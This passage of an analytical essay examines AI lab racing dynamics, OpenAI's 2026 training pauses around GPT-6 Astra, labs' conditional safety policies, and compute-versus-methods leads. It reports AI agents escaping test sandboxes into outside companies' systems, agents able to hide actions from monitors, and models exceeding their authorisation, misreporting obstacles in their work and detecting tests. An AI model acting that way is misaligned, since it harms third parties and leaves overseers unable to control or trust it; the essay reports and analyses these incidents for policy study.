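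Landolt and colleagues then subtract a cost for each week the developer waits. The best head start for Mythos is 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two, since the defender can work on only one at a time. These lengths are very uncertain because nobody has measured the cost of waiting, so the paper assumes one. The case for giving some head start is stronger. Doing so remained the best choice for Mythos in 95 per cent of runs when the researchers varied the AI experts' estimates.

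GPT-5.5 came out a little over two weeks after Project Glasswing began. In the model of attackers and defenders, a defender needs at least four weeks to ship a patch, so a two-week head start ends before the first patch is ready and delays the average exploit by about four days. Partners who had used Mythos for a month before the announcement would have had a head start of about six weeks, which helps much more but still leaves the attacker ahead.

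The real head start may have been longer, because attackers who bought GPT-5.5 had to get past its safeguards and Mythos was still better at writing exploits. But Jordamøn reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos through an outside supplier on the day Anthropic announced it. The group said it was only curious, but criminals who did the same would not have had to wait for GPT-5.5. The model also has a single defender, whereas most organisations that run vulnerable software had no access to Mythos.

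Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for later work, so in their model the developer alone decides how long the head start lasts. In practice, a rival can end it by releasing an equally strong model without safeguards. Waiting longer would then cost the careful developer money without protecting anyone. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Mythos was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5. If that is right, the lead was long enough for the 12-week head start but not the 24-week one.

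## GPT-6 Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. The two companies had been almost level since June. Yet between July and October OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training, kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most users and held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How big Astra's lead was

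Epoch AI first put Astra at 167 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 at 165. Lee gives 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The scores may have dropped because Epoch AI changed its method, a change Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The gap is two points either way, or less than two months of progress.

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162, so OpenAI was two points behind when it released Astra. In August, when OpenAI made most of its decisions about Astra, it was roughly level with Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 also scored about 162.

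On other measures, Astra's position ranges from a large lead to a small deficit. The table includes two of Lee's figures, the tie on Artificial Analysis's composite index, and results from ARC Prize. The FrontierMath and coding-agent scores come from OpenAI's launch figures, as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Best Anthropic score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
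| ECI | 166 | 164 (Fable 5.1) | +2 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 (Fable 5.1) | −3 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 53 (Fable 5.1) | 0 |
| Artificial Analysis coding-agent index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Fable 5) | −1.1 |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% | 87.8% (Fable 5 and 5.1) | +9.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.2% (Opus 5, in July) | +32.5 |

The largest difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. But Opus 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model by September, and it scored only 73.2 per cent on the FrontierMath problems. The ARC-AGI-3 result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a newer harness, Astra scored 99 per cent, according to noze. The change added about 36 points, more than the difference between the two companies' models.

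Software engineering is a large part of what businesses buy these models for, and Astra was level or slightly behind in it, so OpenAI may have felt less secure than its top position on the ECI suggests.

### Who has led since September

Google claimed the lead next, with two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

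It isn't clear how long Google was ahead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Carbon's release to 10 November, a day after Fable 5.2's. But Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.2 already included Carbon, so Google had probably made it available in some form earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Hong notes that it and Fable 5.2 now hold the top two places on the ECI. Fable 5.2 must therefore score at least as high as the original Astra, so Astra's catch-up time is 67 days or less. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic had already matched the original Astra when that model came out.

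### What OpenAI paused, and when

OpenAI took six main steps between July and October.

| Date | Step | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Agents had escaped from a test |
| From 7 August | Stopped Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Astra might be at the "Critical" level for hacking |
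| Until 28 August | Held its largest training run | New security requirements were not yet in place |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted hacking functions | Astra was at the "Critical" level |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had reached the internet |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its instructions |

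In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and Astra was not involved.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The two-week training pause was in addition to these restrictions.

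The separate worry about Astra arose on 6 August. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model was at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

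OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One continuing part of this work is a system that monitors models during training and testing and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. OpenAI expects staff to stop the work being monitored if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

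Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. But smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company still thought it safe to release the model two days later.

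One reason was better resistance to misuse. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards check the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, using the hardest hacking tasks from the original test and planting security systems around them that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and training Astra to respect such limits could have made it better at recognising a trap.

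At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend access through a programme for defenders. In November it also limited a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. It had taken the same approach with GPT-5.5.

The remaining facts about Astra's release are:

| | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Gap before release | 2 points behind |
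| Gap after release | 2 points ahead |
| Catch-up time | 67 days or less |
| Source of the lead | Unclear |
| Testing time | Total unknown; 27 days from the first public warning to release |
| Outside testing | The UK's AISI and Apollo Research, among others |
| System card | At launch |

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's release, but it had never announced a date.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

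In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found several, which OpenAI fixed before restarting on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models no longer had internet access when training resumed.

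Outside reviewers had also found weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the problems that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

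OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. It said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is fairly strong evidence of caution because OpenAI named a specific fault and went without a new flagship for almost two more months, while Google and Anthropic released theirs.

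The fault would also have mattered commercially, because businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that takes unauthorised actions or misreports what it has done. In the original race model, safety only slows developers down, but here a safer AI system was also a better product.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on 30 July, when it said its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

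Both leading developers slowed some of their work in the same summer, shortly after discovering that their models had attacked outsiders, but both kept releasing models.

### Signs of haste

OpenAI's list of releases shows that the pauses did little to interrupt its business. During the second training pause, the company launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September and another, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September. Counting Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI made at least seven product launches in the 75 days to 17 November.

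A training pause mainly affects later models, since a company can keep selling finished ones. GPT-6 Sol and Luna could come out on schedule even though work on their successors had stopped. Smaller models may also need fewer new checks, but OpenAI trained these two with methods similar to Astra's, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

OpenAI also released Astra 27 days after the first warning about it, which was a short time for a model in a new category of danger. The company had worked on the model's safeguards before 7 August, but it had never had to show that safeguards were good enough for a Critical model.

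GPT-6.2 Astra gives more reason for concern. OpenAI's system card, published on launch day, reports several results worse than the original Astra's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main ones. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, was better at evading monitors in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. It was also worse at resisting some attempts to get around its rules, a problem OpenAI partly corrected.

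The first of these faults resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been better than the version OpenAI rejected, but it hadn't returned to the level of the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research.

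All three leading American developers released major models between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic said Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. That is an improvement if the model still blocks as many dangerous requests, but it also removes a disadvantage against competitors. Hindustan Times reported that outside testers, including METR and AISI, examined Fable 5.2 before its release.

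### Why OpenAI slowed down in a close race

Before Astra, OpenAI stopped training and accepted a delay, even though its lead was small in August and September 2026. It had been about as close to Anthropic in May 2024, when it squeezed GPT-4o's Preparedness tests into a week to keep a launch date. If a small lead makes a developer less careful, those two months in 2026 should have been among OpenAI's least careful.

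The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the frontier rises by about one ECI point in that time. If the pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost progress equal to about half of Astra's two-point lead. The actual loss was probably smaller because much of the work continued.

The commercial stakes don't explain the restraint either. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November, so a developer that rushes whenever the commercial stakes are high would have kept going.

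The close race could still have had some effect. With a six-month lead, OpenAI might have tested Astra for much longer. The danger was also greater than in 2024, which the 2013 race model can represent. If the teams come to believe that a disaster would be twice as bad, a rival's victory is only half as bad by comparison, so enmity halves. For a leader with a lead of 0.1, a fall in enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the race is as close as before.

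The incidents are the best explanation for the training pauses. Each pause followed an escape, and OpenAI used it to fix the kind of weakness the escape had exposed. The link is especially clear for the September pause, because Astra was already on sale and OpenAI had announced no new danger rating that could have prompted it.

OpenAI's statements about the first pause conflict. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, said at a briefing that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. In its account of 1 September, OpenAI also said it paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems.

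The higher level of danger better explains the limits on Astra's hacking functions. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason in April, when it expected a long lead, and OpenAI restricted Astra when it had almost no lead. OpenAI had also committed in its written policy to pause development at the Critical level, so some of what it did in August followed from that commitment rather than from a new decision.

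Political pressure probably mattered too. In June the US government had suspended Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, so OpenAI knew that a launch could fail even if the model was ready. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay. Members of Congress were also calling for new safety measures, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act described on Rep. Lieu's website. This pressure gave OpenAI a reason to publicise its caution, but it is a weaker explanation for the internal monitoring, which is expensive and mostly invisible to politicians.

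A planned share sale could make a company more or less careful about releases, because investors may be put off by a model that attacks strangers but also like to see a company in the lead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before its stock-market listing, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI had by then postponed its own listing until 2027, so it was under less pressure to impress investors by a particular date.

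OpenAI may also have expected its rivals to slow down. In the 2013 model, the rival's enmity limits the leader's safety, so the leader can take more precautions only if the rival has also become more afraid of a disaster. Anthropic's disclosure in July gave OpenAI some reason to think Anthropic had become more afraid. But OpenAI stopped training before Anthropic announced its own pauses, and before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September. The expectation that rivals would slow down is a more plausible reason for the second pause, because by then both companies had publicly supported slowing down. Even then, OpenAI couldn't count on Google to slow down, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon just as OpenAI was restarting its training.

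## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer that slows down can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Several companies have therefore written rules that tie their own precautions to how careful their rivals are, or to how close those rivals are in capability. These rules are the companies' clearest statements of how they think competition should affect safety.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

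In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

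Under this clause, close competition from a careful rival would end the race instead of making it more dangerous. In the 2013 race model, the leader cuts its precautions only because the second team minds losing. OpenAI was promising to accept losing to a careful rival, so that rival could take every precaution without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

The clause is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI and judge whether the rival's values were good enough. It has a strong interest in both answers, because it would be the one to stop competing. The clause also does not cover a close race that OpenAI expects to win.

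OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the charter's promise to step aside for a rival as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI no longer made that promise. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. On that view, helping even a careful rival finish first is a poor solution. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it isn't clear whether the promise stands.

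### Lower requirements when a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule that works in the other direction. It covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level of danger without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Such a model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that type of danger, on three conditions:

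- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

The last condition is weak by itself. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50. OpenAI could block only 51 and still be more protective than the rival.

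How far OpenAI can relax its safeguards depends mostly on the condition on overall risk. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little risk if the rival's model is just as good at dangerous tasks, because criminals can already use that one, but they add a lot if OpenAI's model is much better. So although the clause mentions only a rival's carelessness, it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards more when the careless rival is close behind.

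Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from other companies' models. OpenAI has to tell the public only when it adjusts its requirements, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's model had changed the outcome of an ordinary decision.

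Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do much less for society if only one company takes them.

### Whether OpenAI has used its clause

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause, which would require a public announcement. It may have had an opportunity, because it treated GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology from August 2025, and by May 2026 Alibaba had a model that scored three points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI. But a general score doesn't show that a model can help with weapons, so OpenAI would have had to test Alibaba's model and its safeguards before relying on the clause.

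Anthropic, OpenAI's closest American rival, restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, so OpenAI couldn't have used carelessness by Anthropic as an excuse to relax its own safeguards.

OpenAI may soon drop the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and release, but didn't mention rivals. On 1 September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release.

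New laws limit the effect of these clauses, because a company that rewrites its own policy when a rival is careless must still meet its legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California and EU requirements.

### Anthropic's commitment to delay if it leads

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had no such condition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

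Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the earlier policy in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release only if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or "no longer believe[s]" that it has "a significant lead".

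Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months or in points. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of such a lead, so it can carry on if it can't tell how close its rivals are.

Judging by past leads, it would seldom apply. Of the 17 models that set ECI records between March 2023 and April 2026, only GPT-4 went more than six months before a rival matched it. Leads might last longer once AI does most of the research, since a company slightly ahead could then widen its lead. But Anthropic would still have to know what its rivals hadn't released, and it overestimated its lead in hacking before GPT-5.5 came out.

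The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, a model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed or is about to, the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

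The cause of a speed-up can therefore decide whether the commitment applies. Most of Anthropic's estimated range for the speed-up with Mythos Preview is above the required doubling. But the company credited the gain to human researchers, and if that's right, the speed-up wouldn't count under the July wording.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have invoked the clause either, even when it restricted Mythos Preview. Since April, the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. That leaves the company free to be more careful than the rule requires, without committing it to anything.

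### Matching careful rivals

Anthropic's policy also covers the case where competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every rival that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. If just one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

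This kind of conditional promise can strengthen restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, two firms hold back because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. But Anthropic's condition covers all its serious rivals, so one secretive company can keep it from being met. If each of five rivals had an 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence, independently of the others, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

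Most of the clauses depend on facts that rivals keep private:

| Clause | Trigger | What the developer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | The rival's chance of success within two years, and its values |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival is careless | The danger of the rival's model, the quality of its safeguards, and the effect of relaxing OpenAI's own |
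| Google DeepMind's framework | Others don't adopt similar protocols | Which precautions other developers take |
| Anthropic's policy | All serious rivals are careful | The safety measures of every such rival |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic has a significant lead | Whether any rival will soon have a highly capable model |

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to apply, at least once a rival has released its model, because OpenAI can then test the model and try to get around its safeguards. The charter and Anthropic's lead clause both require a forecast.

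### The case for conditional rules

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe. If others carry on without strong protections, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in both February and July 2026 that this situation had "not yet arisen".

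The argument is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 set it back by about one ECI point at most. A full year's pause would set it back by about 14 points if all progress stopped, which is more than o1's 8.4-point lead in December 2024.

The argument also assumes that the company making it is one of the careful ones. Every developer can believe this about itself, and those that do have a reason to stay at the front. OpenAI made a version of the argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge" because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

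OpenAI's argument in its framework is narrower and concerns how much good a safeguard does when a more dangerous product is available elsewhere. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal needs only one model that will help, but much less sense for accidents. Suppose two companies' models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe unaided, for a total risk of 9.75 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls by 3.8 points to 5.95 per cent. It would have fallen by 4 points if the other company's model had been perfectly safe, so a careless rival hardly reduces the value of preventing one's own accidents. OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face in July 2026 whatever safeguards other companies had.

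Strict rules can also encourage a company to deceive itself. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take very expensive precautions or pause if a model reached a new level of danger. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

### The case against them

Critics reply that these rules remove restraint when it matters most. A company far ahead risks little by promising to wait. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close or reckless, which is when Anthropic's commitment lapses and OpenAI may lower its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it was published. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even without a careless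 rival, because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change is smaller than it looks. He points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

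I think the critics are right about the lead clause, because it creates a new version of the incentive that GovAI describes. Anthropic could avoid a pause under the old policy by underestimating its own model, and under the new one it can also do so by overestimating its rivals. As a partial check, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from both its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But these checks apply to its published risk reports, and Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.

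### What written rules reveal about closeness

Anthropic's lead clause is unusually direct support for the closeness hypothesis, because in it a developer promises in writing to be more cautious with a large lead than with a small one. The clause resembles the 2013 race model, but in that model the leader's safety falls gradually as its lead shrinks, whereas Anthropic's commitment ends all at once.

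The dates fit too. Anthropic's best model was more than six points behind GPT-4 when the company promised to pause in September 2023. By the time it dropped the promise in February 2026, the best public models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were within a point of one another. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, during one of Google's short leads.

But the promise to pause had also become harder to keep. In 2023, no model was close to the danger levels that would have triggered a pause, so the promise barely constrained Anthropic. By 2026, Anthropic might have had to pause. A company could abandon a promise just because it had become hard to keep, even if its rivals were far behind.

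Companies also don't always behave as their rules suggest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview though its policy didn't require it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, when neither had a significant lead. A written rule is only the minimum a company has promised to do, so it isn't enough to predict how careful the company will be when a rival is close, especially if the company can rewrite the rule first.

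## Leads from new methods and leads from more compute

Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only while it has a significant lead, so it matters how long such leads can last. Leads from more compute should last longer than leads from new methods, because a rival needs more time to get chips and finish a long training run than to read a paper or hire someone who knows the method. The two clearest cases seem to fit this expectation.

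### GPT-4's year and o1's six months

OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 probably came from compute, and it held the top ECI score for 352 days. OpenAI's lead with o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 came from a new method and lasted 194 days.

But the frontier was rising almost twice as fast during the second lead.

| | GPT-4 | o1-preview and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best rival | 6.5 points | 6.6 points |
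| Pace of the frontier | 8 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Lead converted to months | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Months until a rival took the top score | 11.6 | 6.4 |

The leads were almost equal in points, and each lasted about a fifth longer than the conversion predicts. The faster pace is enough to explain the whole difference in how long they lasted. By 2024 there were also more developers with the money to compete. The comparison can't show which kind of lead lasts longer, because it includes only one of each and much else changed between them.

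### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more models to separate the effects of compute and methods. "Secret sauce" is their term for whatever lets one developer get better results than others from the same compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens.

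Their regression is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{error}$$

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term is the secret sauce, and the error covers whatever is peculiar to one model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so a model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent with ten times the compute.

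Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the differences in performance. Which developer made the model explains 14 to 18 per cent in the main results and up to 34 per cent in smaller samples. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range can be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

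Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to compute. The exact shares are 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These shares appear to compare each model with one trained using about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B took, because the published coefficients reproduce both shares with that baseline. They don't measure how much of the gap between two rivals comes from compute.

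The gain from one frontier model to the next is more informative. The first column of figures comes from the study. The second is based on the same coefficients and the assumption that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Published | With ten times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
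| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Total, in log-odds | +2.5 | +2.5 |

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 operations. That is about 19 times the tenfold figure tmychow gives in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* for the model's main training run. With the lower figure, compute still accounts for about three-quarters of the gain.

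Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best late model. They still find that compute dominates, but their table has an error: the parts add up to 1.2, while the printed total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply 1.8. The study also seems to count all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although the model uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. That puts its training compute at 10^25.8 operations, 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same slope, extra compute explains only about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3.

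The study is also limited because it relies on one benchmark. A repeat with hard mathematics problems gave similar results, but neither test covers long software tasks, which now matter most to many customers. The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. This tends to underrate new methods, since reasoning was the most important one of the period. Adding these models makes frontier progress look less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

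The advantage from proprietary methods seems to differ little among the leading developers. The estimates imply that OpenAI got about 10 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to distinguish the two companies from small developers or from each other. The regression also gives each developer a single average for the whole period, so it can't detect a lead in methods that lasts six months.

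### How quickly better methods replace compute

If methods improve and spread, a rival can match an older model with less compute than the leader used. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens. They measured how much capability rose with compute within three families of Llama models, where Meta had kept the training method the same. They used this to estimate how much of the rise in frontier capability came from extra compute, and attributed the rest to better methods.

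Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. If they follow the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the factor is nine. Mertens and colleagues estimate a lower rate for shared progress, about 3.5 times a year, or 7.5 times over the whole study. Almost all of that gain came before mid-2024, perhaps because later improvements went into the reasoning models that their study excluded.

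At a yearly factor of *g*, shared progress makes up for a compute advantage of *R* after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | To offset a fivefold advantage | To offset a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 15 months | 22 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 15 months |
| 9 times | 9 months | 13 months |

GPT-4 took a little over five times as much compute as Claude 2, so the catch-up time predicted in the middle row is close to the actual one. This is weak confirmation, because Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50. A fivefold advantage lasts five months if the factor is 50 and never disappears if it is 1. Rivals can also buy more compute while methods improve, which shortens all of these times.

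### GPT-5 and methods that need compute

A developer can also have a large compute lead without having the best model. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model, but Ho and colleagues' estimates put it about 4.5 ECI points below the older o1. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and considered this a disaster. The extra compute did help, since by tmychow's calculation GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as expected from the trend among Meta's Llama 3 models. But OpenAI had found another way to improve its models that took less compute.

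OpenAI then probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025). Language models first learn from huge amounts of text in pre-training, and post-training then shapes their behaviour. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods, which are part of post-training, let a developer cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, with $2 million of post-training in both cases, $20 million of pre-training achieves what used to take $200 million.

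OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result should have been even better. Epoch AI thinks that this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had, and that competition made it unwilling to wait. In this case a close race seems to have affected the size of the model OpenAI built, apart from any effect on testing.

Reasoning methods took little compute at first, then much more. DeepSeek needed only about 6 per cent more compute to turn its base model into R1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months. By October 2026 American developers were using more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to *China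 increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an article from The Economist in Hindustan Times.

A lead from a new method can turn into a lead from more compute. Rivals find it easiest to catch up while the method is new and small experiments bring large gains. Once everyone uses the method, the developer that can afford the most training has the advantage.

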